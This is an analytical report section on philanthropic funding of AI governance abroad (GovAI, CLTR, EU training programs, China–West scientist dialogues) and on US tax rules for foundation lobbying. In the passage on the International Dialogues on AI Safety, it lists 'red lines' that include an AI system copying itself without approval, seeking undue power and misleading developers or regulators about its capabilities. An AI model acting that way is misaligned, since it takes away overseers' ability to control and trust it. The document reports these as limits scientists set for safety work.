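A rule on chips or AI models does less good if it covers only one country. Muehlhauser had worried since 2020 that strict American or European regulation could help developers in less careful countries, a problem that better policy in Washington can't solve alone. Open Philanthropy has funded AI governance work abroad for about as long as it has funded think tanks in Washington, but the sums are much smaller, and more than three-quarters of the money abroad went to Britain.

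### GovAI's move out of Oxford

Open Philanthropy first funded Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI in 2017, when he was at Yale. It later recommended a gift of £323,646 (about $430,000) to the University of Oxford so that he could lead the same work at its Future of Humanity Institute. His group there became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American nonprofit that also handles money for Berkeley's researchers. GovAI planned to use the grant for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy let a committee set the amount by combining the members' judgments.

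GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but for a time still relied on other organizations to receive its money. In 2023, the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several projects linked to effective altruism, accepted a donation on GovAI's behalf, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* shows that by 2025 GovAI had its own corporation, which could take donations directly.

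The table combines ten grants from Open Philanthropy's own list with a later one from Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Building the field of AI governance |
| Between 2020 and 2023 | $69,732 | A workshop on computing power and a research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
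| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support, in two grants lasting two and three years |
| February 2025 | $3,436,820 | General support and field-building |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |

These grants total $15.8 million, excluding a May 2025 grant that Good Ventures mentions without giving an amount. About three-fifths of the $15.8 million came in the nine months from October 2024.

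GovAI depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, though it has other funders. The largest donation to GovAI that Longterm Wiki lists from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was $756,000 in 2025, most of it a matching pledge. Open Philanthropy's published grants to GovAI that year totaled more than eight times that amount.

GovAI started in Britain, but its work isn't especially focused on Britain. Its researchers helped write the 2023 paper on regulating frontier models and the 2024 paper on computing power, which were at least as relevant to the US government as to the British one. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI also trains people who then take jobs elsewhere, so readers can infer little from its location about which governments benefit from the money.

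### Other British grantees

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, works more directly on British policy. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to CLTR of £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*). It filed the grant under both biosecurity and AI, so only part of the money is for AI governance.

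Open Philanthropy also promised to match every pound that other donors gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), up to £3 million, according to the think tank's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024). Matching gives a grantee a good reason to look for other supporters early, which CSET put off for years. But even if other donors gave the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would have supplied £7 million, or 70%, of CLTR's resulting £10 million.

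Oxford got its largest AI governance grant after GovAI had left the university. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years from March 2025 to create a program in technical AI governance that will support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Few people know enough about both chips and treaties to design the verification that a compute agreement would need, so training more of them seems a good role for a university.

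Open Philanthropy also gave Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government $264,666 over two years for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft, a problem RAND had also studied. Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin lead the project. Martin was the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and knows the British agencies that might have to help.

The Tony Blair Institute, a large organization that the former prime minister founded to advise governments, is closer to the established Washington think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave it $636,000 over two years for Jakob Mökander's small team to publish papers, host roundtables and prepare briefings, according to Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives*. Governments already listened to the institute when it received the grant.

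### Small sums in the European Union

The EU passed the first binding rules for companies that develop frontier AI, but Open Philanthropy's published grants to groups focused on EU policy or based in the EU total only about $3.1 million. That is far less than it gave Oxford's technical program.

Most of the $3.1 million paid for training. The Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, first received $662,378 from Open Philanthropy in July 2024. Good Ventures lists two later grants to the network totaling $1,493,840. Training for Good received $461,069 for its seven-month EU Tech Policy Fellowship and general running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*.

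Talos works much like Horizon does in Washington. Its fellows take an eight-week course on EU policy, spend a week meeting policymakers in Brussels and then work for four to six months at a think tank or similar organization. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors choose charitable projects to fund, Talos said it had 66 graduates, including some at the EU's AI Office and others in senior jobs at Brussels think tanks. It hopes to have more than 400 by 2030. Such an appeal will feature the most successful graduates, and it doesn't show how many would have found similar jobs anyway.

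Open Philanthropy made only one of its EU grants before negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023. The Act became law the following summer. The grant, made in March 2022, gave €390,528 (about $444,000) to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank now called Interface, for reports on AI talent and chip supply, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*. This research was useful background, but it wasn't about what the Act should require of developers.

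Open Philanthropy made the training grants early enough to supply people for work on the code of practice, published in July 2025, and for enforcing the Act. But its clearest links to this work are through grantees it didn't fund as European groups. Anderljung was at GovAI, and Christoph Winter, who advised the AI Office on the code, runs LawAI.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a grant to The Future Society, a nonprofit that worked on both the Act and the code. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may still have helped The Future Society, which hosts Talos fellows. The AI Standards Lab received $200,000 from Good Ventures to develop standards and risk-management frameworks. This work could help companies comply with the Act, but the grant description doesn't limit it to Europe, so the $3.1 million doesn't include it.

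Open Philanthropy might have given more in Brussels than its own grant entries show. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among its supporters. Open Philanthropy pays some of its grants through an account at that foundation, but the foundation also serves many unrelated donors, so the listing doesn't show which donor chose to fund CFG.

Other funders have contributed modest amounts. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced $129,000 for the Talos fellowship (*Talos Network*, 2026).

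### International organizations

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva, where many UN agencies have offices. It received $1,461,194 over two years in general support for its work on international cooperation over frontier AI, according to Good Ventures. In July 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for the Global AI Risks Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*. Duncan Cass-Beggs runs this project at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

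Open Philanthropy has also funded work with intergovernmental organizations. It gave €720,000 (about $770,000) to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, for a joint project with the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Open Philanthropy said the project was to develop policies that could reduce existential risks from AI. The OECD can't make its members, which are mostly wealthy countries, adopt a policy, but governments often borrow from its work. For example, the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

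Open Philanthropy had earlier offered the World Economic Forum a much smaller grant, of up to $50,000, for a workshop with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The grant had less to do with catastrophe, since the workshop was part of a series on how to maximize productivity and human well-being, according to Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum — Global AI Council Workshop*.

These organizations can draft an agreement and keep officials talking about it, but the United States and China would have to accept the limits it sets. A think tank in Geneva has few ways to persuade either of them. The more direct approach is to bring together people the two governments might listen to.

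### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Open Philanthropy gave the Safe AI Forum $1,167,513 in two grants for its work on AI policy. The forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere discuss extreme risks. The forum began as a project inside the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, which handled its legal and financial affairs, but it was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

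The main public product of each dialogue is a short statement that participants sign in their own names. Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- take actions to gain undue power;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
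- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

A meeting in Venice that September called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verifying safety claims.

No government has to follow these statements. The scientists who attend tend to be worried already, so their agreement doesn't show what Chinese or American researchers think in general. But officials can pick up a finished proposal when relations improve, and they may trust it more if respected scientists from their own country have signed it. The participants also get to know people they could call after an accident. These contacts may be more valuable than the statements, but their value is almost impossible to measure from outside.

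Governments can also arrange similar meetings. Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A government's invitation carries more diplomatic weight than a nonprofit's, but private scientists can meet when their governments aren't speaking and say things an official delegation couldn't.

The forum has at least one other substantial donor. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The foundation is also American, so its support does little to make the dialogues look less like an American project.

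### Legal checks and distrust

Coefficient Giving accepted proposals from any country in its last open call, but warned that grants to charities outside the United States might need extra due diligence. US tax law is one reason. An American private foundation generally has two choices when it funds a foreign charity. It can get a qualified adviser's opinion that the charity is equivalent to an American public charity. Otherwise, it must investigate the charity before paying, sign an agreement restricting how the charity uses the money, collect reports on the spending and report the grant to the tax authorities. A foundation that does neither owes a tax of 20% of the grant. Similar rules apply to donor-advised funds.

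Much of this work is the same whatever the size of the grant. If the checks cost $10,000 in staff time and legal fees, they add 50% to the cost of a $20,000 grant but only 0.2% to the cost of a $5 million one. This and the grantmakers' shortage of time favor large foreign organizations over small ones. A US charity that passes the money on can take over some of the work. That may be why GovAI's 2020 grant went through the Berkeley nonprofit, though Open Philanthropy didn't give a reason.

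China's rules are much stricter. Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have had to either register an office, which the police supervise, or work with a Chinese partner that files each temporary activity with the police. Chinese organizations may not accept money from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither. Inviting individual scientists to a meeting is usually easier than funding an institute in Beijing, though a meeting held in China still needs a local partner. American export controls and sanctions require more checks if a grant might involve restricted technology or institutions.

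The effect of distrust of American donors on this work is harder to document. Europeans have a clear reason for such distrust, because the EU regulates Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. A group that uses his money to train future EU officials can expect the questions that Horizon faced in Washington. Groups that lobby EU institutions generally have to join a public register, where nonprofits list their main funders. But the register is less informative when the listed funder is a donor-advised fund that hides who chose to make the grant.

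Chinese officials may see an American funder's interest in AI safety as another attempt to slow their country down, especially while Washington restricts chip sales. American politicians may ask why a US philanthropist is helping Chinese scientists. The safest subjects for cooperation are therefore those that would not help either country build more powerful systems, such as how to verify that a country is keeping an agreement.

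### How the money divides by region

The table totals the published awards by region. The Australian row includes only $580,236 for the advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy, as listed by Open Philanthropy, and $20,000 for a 2024 conference, as listed in Longterm Wiki's *Gradient Institute — Australian AI Safety Forum*.

| Region | Published awards | Share | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $27.7 million | 79% | GovAI |
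| International, including the dialogues with China | $3.7 million | 11% | Simon Institute |
| European Union | $3.1 million | 9% | Talos Network |
| Australia | $0.6 million | 2% | Good Ancestors Policy |

The total of $35.1 million is a minimum, and the British share includes CLTR's work on biosecurity. The table also leaves out $2,320,000 for Global Shield, an international group that campaigns on all kinds of catastrophic risk. Including it would raise the international amount to $6.1 million, still less than a quarter of Britain's.

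The division between the United States and everywhere else is clearer. The $35.1 million, spread over roughly eight years, is only slightly more than RAND's AI gifts, about a third of what CSET received, and about a quarter of what Muehlhauser's team directed in 2025 alone. Some American grantees work on other countries, but they write mainly for American officials. CSET, for example, translates Chinese documents, and RAND has a center for China studies.

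This concentration made sense while the leading AI companies and their main regulators were American. It is harder to defend in the case of the EU, which was writing binding rules for those companies while Congress was still holding forums on AI.

### A team for international policy and a new funder

Muehlhauser had helped recruit Caleb Watney to take over US policy, and Muehlhauser's team has had "International Policy" in its name since July 2026. Coefficient Giving said that Muehlhauser's team might still make some US grants, but hoped that Watney would eventually handle all of them. The new name doesn't mean that a particular sum is set aside for work abroad, and the team also funds technical and strategic research that isn't specific to any country. But Muehlhauser should have more time for foreign grants, and lack of time had been the main constraint on them.

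Earlier in 2026, Coefficient Giving had advertised for a China specialist to look for projects that help people in China contribute to AI safety or that improve cooperation with Western countries. It named the International Dialogues on AI Safety as an example. Applicants had to speak fluent Mandarin and have a strong background in Chinese politics, business or a related subject. A grantmaker without that knowledge would struggle to tell an independent Chinese researcher from one repeating official policy, or know which projects could get a participant into trouble.

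Another funder has begun to consider countries other than the two leading ones. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how "middle powers" such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU could make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications closed on October 23, 2026.

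Astralis Foundation thinks the first AI systems that can automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, probably within a decade. It argues that other countries still have influence through their chip suppliers, data centers, markets and diplomats. They could also test models independently or act as neutral inspectors for an agreement between the two powers. Chip suppliers are the most convincing source of influence, because the most advanced chip factories need Dutch lithography machines. A foreign testing institute has less power, because it usually needs an American company's permission to examine a model before release.

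The $10 million is more than the $7.4 million in Open Philanthropy awards that the table lists outside the United States and Britain. But Astralis's view of what to fund may not be very different from Open Philanthropy's. Julian Hazell, who announced Open Philanthropy's call for proposals in 2024, was one of two people who drafted the Astralis call. Its six advisers include Anderljung from GovAI and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative that Open Philanthropy funded in 2025.

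## Research, advocacy and lobbying: what the law allows and what was funded

US tax law limits how Open Philanthropy's main donors can fund lobbying. They give through Good Ventures, a private foundation, meaning a charity funded by one or a few donors. Congress taxes private foundations' spending on lobbying, but the rules leave a lot of room for research and advice, and even for grants to charities that lobby.

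### The tax and what it covers

A private foundation owes a tax of 20% on whatever it spends on lobbying, under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*. A manager who knowingly agrees to the spending owes another 5%. If a foundation paid a firm $100,000 to lobby for an AI bill, it would owe $20,000 and the manager could owe $5,000. The foundation would owe a second tax of $100,000 if it didn't correct the mistake in time, usually by trying to get the money back.

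Public charities may do some lobbying without paying tax, but for foundations the tax on lobbying works in practice as a ban. The IRS (1999) explained in its manual that any amount a foundation spends on lobbying is taxable, and that a foundation can lose its status for repeated or flagrant violations.

The IRS recognizes two kinds of lobbying, direct and grassroots. A message to legislators, their staff or other officials who help shape legislation is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a position on it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it does the same and also encourages people to act, for example by calling their senator. The legislation can be a specific proposal that a group wants Congress to adopt, even if it isn't a bill yet, or a treaty under negotiation that would need the Senate's consent.

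The tax on lobbying applies to attempts to influence legislation, not regulations or company policies. A foundation can pay someone to argue for tighter chip export controls at the Commerce Department, which writes them, or to press an AI company to publish its safety tests. It can also pay for a briefing that tells Senate staff how someone could steal a model, as long as the speaker takes no position on a bill. Much of American AI policy since 2022 has come from agencies, the White House and voluntary agreements, so the tax, though severe, does not apply to much of the work.

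### Research and requested advice

Even a report that endorses a bill can avoid the tax. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which may take a side if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The foundation or its grantee must also not limit the results to people on one side of the issue. A think tank could publish a study concluding that Congress should pass the SAFE AI Act if the study dealt properly with the evidence against the bill.

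The study loses this protection if it directly tells readers to act. In one of the rule's examples, an organization publishes a balanced study of a pesticide, supports a Senate bill to ban the pesticide and names the undecided members of the committee. The study still counts as research, but it becomes lobbying if it adds "You should write to the undecided committee members".

Later use can also change how the law treats a report. In another example, an organization spends $5,000 on a fair and detailed report about illegal drugs, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. If the organization had done little else to distribute the report, the whole cost counts as lobbying. If it had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, as it would with ordinary research, only the cost of the mailing counts. In either case, a foundation that gave a public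 charity the money for such a report would usually owe no tax. It would owe tax if it made the grant mainly for lobbying, or if it knew or should have known that the charity was preparing the report mainly for that purpose.

The rule also exempts technical advice that a legislative body or one of its committees requests in writing, as long as the answer is available to all of its members. A phone call from a senator's office or a letter from a single senator doesn't qualify. The written request can ask for opinions and recommendations as well as facts, and the reply doesn't have to be balanced.

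This exception suits established think tanks best, because a committee is more likely to write to an institution it already knows. A new group that meets mostly with individual offices has to either rely on the research exception, avoid taking positions on bills, or count the meetings as lobbying.

### How foundation money can support lobbying

A foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies, and it owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark the money for that purpose. A spoken agreement counts as an earmark. The rule's first example allows a grant to a charity that tells the foundation in advance that it does a small amount of lobbying.

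General support therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one. Open Philanthropy could give a policy organization money without deciding how much of it would go to lobbying, but using a Good Ventures grant to order a campaign for a particular bill would expose the foundation to the tax. Open Philanthropy was already inclined to pick people it trusted and let them choose their work, and the law encouraged this. Many recipients of such support, including CSET, don't lobby at all.

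Project grants have a numerical limit. A foundation may pay for a project that includes lobbying if it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying and gives no more than the part of the budget for other activities. Suppose a charity plans a $1 million project on AI standards and intends to spend $100,000 of that on lobbying:

$1,000,000 − $100,000 = $900,000

The foundation may give up to $900,000, and the charity has to raise the remaining $100,000 elsewhere. If the foundation gives the full $1 million, $100,000 of the grant is taxable and the foundation owes $20,000 in tax.

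The limit applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations that gave $500,000 each would cover the entire budget, including lobbying, and neither would owe any tax. So a project with several donors can lobby more easily than one that depends on a single foundation. Many of Open Philanthropy's grantees depended on a single foundation.

A foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a three-year project that costs $100,000 a year, half of it for lobbying. A foundation pays $40,000 for the first year and then learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying. The first payment remains untaxed because the foundation acted in good faith. If it pays another $40,000 and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

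None of this helps much with a 501(c)(4) organization, which may lobby without a fixed limit. A private foundation that funds one must oversee how the group spends the grant and forbid it to spend any of it on lobbying.

### What a public charity may spend

Public charities have limits of their own. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a vague standard that makes cautious lawyers nervous. Most public charities can instead choose the "expenditure test", which sets the limit as a declining share of what the charity spends on its mission each year. For a charity that spends $10 million, the calculation is:

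| Part of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| **Total** | | **$650,000** |

The charity can spend the full $650,000 limit on meetings with legislators, but no more than a quarter of it, or $162,500, on grassroots lobbying.

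The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Under the U.S. Code's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation*, a charity that exceeds either limit owes a tax of 25% of the excess, so the charity in this example would owe $25,000 if it spent $750,000 on direct lobbying. A charity that normally exceeds a limit by more than half, generally measured over four years, loses its tax exemption.

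A $10 million think tank could therefore employ two or three well-paid lobbyists and still spend more than 90% of its money on research. The law does little to explain why so many policy groups have no lobbyists. But $162,500 would pay for only a small part of a national advertising campaign for a bill, so large public appeals usually need a 501(c)(4).

### The company and the Action Fund

One way Open Philanthropy worked on policy outside the foundation was through its program staff, who typically work for its LLC rather than a charity. According to its October 2025 notice, new policy advisers would work alongside a director of government relations, do "engagement and advocacy" in Washington, meet people in government and build coalitions.

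An ordinary company doesn't owe the foundation tax on what it spends, so its staff presumably have more freedom to discuss bills than foundation employees would. Good Ventures still couldn't pay the company to lobby without owing the tax itself. Open Philanthropy also told applicants in the notice that it did not expect them to have to register as lobbyists. Registration is a separate legal question. The federal requirement generally applies only to people who spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months, so an adviser could lobby occasionally without having to register.

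The other vehicle was the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, now the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4). It dates from 2016, and its directors in 2024 included Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Karnofsky, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* (2026). It can lobby directly and give general support to other 501(c)(4) groups, which Good Ventures can't do in the same way. The donors get no tax deduction for money they give it.

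Only part of the Action Fund's money went to AI work. Its largest grant in 2024 was $6.4 million to a group that works on criminal justice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group in Washington, received $2,948,728 in general support. GovAI received $400,000, though that sum may overlap with grants on Open Philanthropy's public list. Grantable reports total giving for the year as $16.8 million in one place and $37.4 million in another, so the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation was between 8% and 18% of the total.

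That grant is the clearest sign that Open Philanthropy paid for AI advocacy as well as research before 2025. It was about the size of the first grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made the same year, but its recipient had much more freedom to lobby.

### The Action Fund's lobbyists

The Action Fund has also hired lobbyists itself, though apparently not for AI. It began doing so in 2021, according to *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch. The fund paid one firm $110,000 that year to seek more government spending on pandemic prevention, and another firm lobbied on rapid COVID-19 tests.

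Open Philanthropy Action Fund's lobbyists have come from Kyle House Group, a Washington firm, since 2023. The disclosures in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund* mention the budget for the State Department and foreign operations and a bill on foreign aid. Open Philanthropy's *Kyle House Group Aid Policy Strategy* (2024) describes a $900,000 contract for advice on global aid policy and advocacy for selected goals in the United States. Open Philanthropy's *Global Aid Policy* lists another contract in 2025, for $930,000.

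Kyle House Group's reports to the Senate fit this description. Its first-quarter 2025 filing shows $110,000 from the Action Fund for work on foreign assistance, "with a focus on cost-effectiveness and innovation". The firm's three lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate and the State Department.

The reports for 2026 are less clear. Legis1 (2026), a political data service, found two for the second quarter, each listing $110,000 and the same four lobbyists but no subject. It didn't explain why there were two, so the total could be $110,000 or $220,000. Legis1 guessed at a connection with AI because the funder supports AI fellowships, but the lobbying firm's earlier work makes foreign aid much more likely.

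The Action Fund's influence on AI legislation has therefore probably come through its grantees. If their lobbying appears in the register, it is listed under their own names, so a search for Open Philanthropy would miss it.

### The complaint that funders bought too much research

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that asked Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In the spring of 2025, he warned that CAIP would close within 30 days unless it found money. Most of the field's institutional donors had turned it down, and it closed soon afterward. He argued in a seven-part series, summarized in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), that funders had paid for many policy ideas but for hardly anyone to promote them.

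Green-Lowe used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He then assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional advocate, which lowered the ratio to about 2.8.

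The count is rough. He left out the 22 people at Epoch AI and his own ten employees, whom he expected to lose their jobs. Adding CAIP's staff as advocates would lower the first ratio to about 3.1, and also adding Epoch's as researchers would raise it to 3.4. His use of job titles matters more than these omissions. He counted a "policy analyst" or "fellow" as a researcher, though some people with those titles spend much of their week briefing congressional staff. He also kept the list of names private, so other people can't easily check his classifications.

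In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former CAIP employee estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding. That funding includes money for technical safety research, so the estimate doesn't show how funders divided their policy money.

Green-Lowe's main argument is that policy research reduces risk only if it helps someone change the law or a company's behavior, so its value depends on how many people can use it. He compared it to surveying land for new houses. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but a two-person crew would be foolish to have one member survey full-time.

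The comparison makes sense, but the best ratio of researchers to advocates depends on how much an additional researcher helps the advocates, which nobody has measured. If one more researcher made each of 56 advocates 1% more effective, the gain would equal about half an advocate, so the money would do more good paying for another advocate. At 2%, the researcher would be worth slightly more than an advocate. Some research probably helps by more than 2%, such as a design that makes an unworkable bill workable, but a lot of it probably adds nothing.

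He also ranked work by how many steps it is from a change in the law: persuading politicians is one step away, drafting a bill two, commenting on other people's proposals three, and general papers about risks or methods at least four. He thought drafting deserved perhaps 10% or 20% of the field's effort. He wrote that many good ideas were "orphaned" because nobody had turned them into legal text or taken them to Congress. This is the most persuasive part of his argument, and it applies directly to Open Philanthropy, which for years had funded a great deal of research but few specific proposals.

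His experience in Congress supports the point that many offices needed basic information more than new studies. In late 2024, at least five offices, some with members on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressional district office asked him for material explaining what a data center was. He estimated that the average staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

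Companies had far more people to fill that time. Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, counted 299 federal lobbyists at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, most of whom also worked on other subjects. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. That number includes people working on data centers and self-driving cars, and many of them did not oppose safety rules.

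### Whether to wait

Green-Lowe knew that Muehlhauser had hesitated because a successful policy might do more harm than good. By 2025, he thought this caution was out of date. He put the cost of CAIP's strict proposals at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. Against that he set a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million:

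0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000,000,000

The sum shows that even a costly rule is worth having if it reduces the risk slightly, but not whether the rule would reduce it, which was Muehlhauser's question. If the rule also had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe of that size, say by giving the lead to a more reckless country, the expected benefit would be zero.

Green-Lowe answered that concern. He thought companies' threats to leave the United States were a bluff, since they already pay a great deal to stay in expensive cities, and he expected few AI experts to move their families to China. A reader replied that investment could shift even if no company moved, because new data centers might be built elsewhere. Green-Lowe accepted that a policy might reduce American influence somewhat, but he thought lowering the risk of catastrophe justified that loss.

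His stronger argument was about time. He estimated that even a bill with overwhelming support in May 2025 would probably not have produced working regulations until October 2027, because Congress had to pass it and an agency had to hire staff and write rules. If advocates first needed about three years to build a mass movement, regulations would not start to change companies' behavior until 2030. People also learn politics mostly by practicing it, so a field that waited for better advocates would have trouble getting them. He wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of existing groups, pay recruiters and commit funding for several years, because experienced lobbyists with mortgages won't leave their jobs for a six-month grant.

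The writer Anton Leicht has warned that a badly timed campaign can strengthen the opposition and make later attempts harder. Green-Lowe answered that companies would fight a serious bill whenever it appeared. Companies probably would, but politicians' reactions are less fixed. A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that cooperation with the Biden administration had turned Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe partly agreed, and said advocates should have insisted on supporters from both parties.

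### The case for research

Research is usually safer to fund than advocacy, as the former CAIP employee acknowledged. A bad paper mostly wastes money, but bad advocacy can tie an issue to one political party or help pass a law that is hard to repeal. A funder can reasonably demand more from an advocacy group's leaders than from a scholar, but the employee thought funders had demanded too much.

CAIP's history is weak evidence of a bias against advocacy. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and in three cases offices accepted its edits to draft bills. But according to the same account, it hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding team members early amid disagreements about strategy. Several people familiar with the funding told the author that these problems, more than any dislike of advocacy, explained the lack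 of money. The author didn't know how much CAIP had achieved.

Another worry is that a weak group takes up staff time that a better one could have used. This is a serious concern if staff really have less than half an hour a year for AI. The former employee counters that Representative Bill Foster attended a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety events. Foster is only one congressman, and he has a physics doctorate, so his example doesn't prove much about the average office, but it does show that a good first meeting can make people want another.

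Advocates also need research more than the surveying comparison suggests, because AI changes while a bill is in Congress. CAIP's model bill used computing thresholds, which can soon go out of date, so Green-Lowe included a government office to update them. That office would have to rely on measurements like those Epoch AI publishes, and much of its work would look like the abstract research he wanted fewer people to do.

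Research can also produce an answer its supporters don't want, as when RAND found no added risk of biological attack from language models. An organization trying to pass a bill has little reason to publish such a result.

The opposing argument is that some knowledge comes only from putting policies into effect, so delaying the first modest laws also delays the research. A participant in the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Best practices already exist* argued that incident reports, safety tests and disclosure rules would supply the data needed to judge whether stronger measures were necessary.

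Both sides have a point, but about different periods. In 2020, a large lobbying effort on transformative AI would have had few listeners and little to propose. By 2023, the shortage of people who could draft and promote policies had become a weakness. Open Philanthropy's long search for someone to lead its advocacy suggests that the imbalance Green-Lowe saw came partly from difficulty hiring.

Charity law probably added to it. Foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs often can't support a 501(c)(4), and the former CAIP employee estimated that this makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to such groups. Open Philanthropy had less excuse than most funders, because the Action Fund existed to make such grants. The law also allowed Good Ventures to give general support to public charities that lobbied within their legal limits.

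### The search for campaign specialists

Green-Lowe blamed the imbalance partly on who made the grants. He counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political expert on the funders' AI safety teams, and thought they naturally preferred work they understood. Within a year of his posts, Coefficient Giving began looking for different people.

Coefficient Giving's governance team advertised for a grantmaker in strategic communications, with applications due on January 19, 2026. *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* asked for at least five years of experience in fields such as public affairs, advocacy or electoral campaigns, but didn't require grantmaking experience. The new hire would decide which audiences mattered most and fund polls, media work, coalitions, spokesperson training and advertising campaigns. The job would mostly involve thinking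 of projects and persuading people to run them, but also making quick grants when opportunities came up.

In a spring hiring notice, the team also sought a political and campaign strategist who had run or funded issue advocacy, and a coalition expert who could help build "durable cross-partisan support" for AI governance. The team still invited technical specialists to apply, so Coefficient Giving was adding political skills while keeping its research program.

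The work described in these notices goes well beyond the advice and seminars that Open Philanthropy had favored in 2020. Some of the old caution remains, since the communications grantmaker had to be able to foresee how a campaign might backfire. But the notices describe plans without specifying how much money would go to communications, and hiring a campaign expert doesn't mean that a campaign was funded.

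Who could pay for an advertisement would depend on its wording. A foundation could fund one that explained how AI might help attackers damage a power grid. If the advertisement urged viewers to tell their senators to vote for the MONITOR Act, it would be grassroots lobbying, on which a charity could spend only a small part of its budget. The Action Fund could pay for either version. Election law also applies to advertisements for or against candidates, and political committees pay for many of them.

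## Grantees of the left, the center and the right

Funding advocates doesn't help much if only one party will listen to them. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen listed keeping AI safety bipartisan among the principles behind Open Philanthropy's grants, and gave "the structure of U.S. government policymaking" as a reason. They didn't elaborate, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

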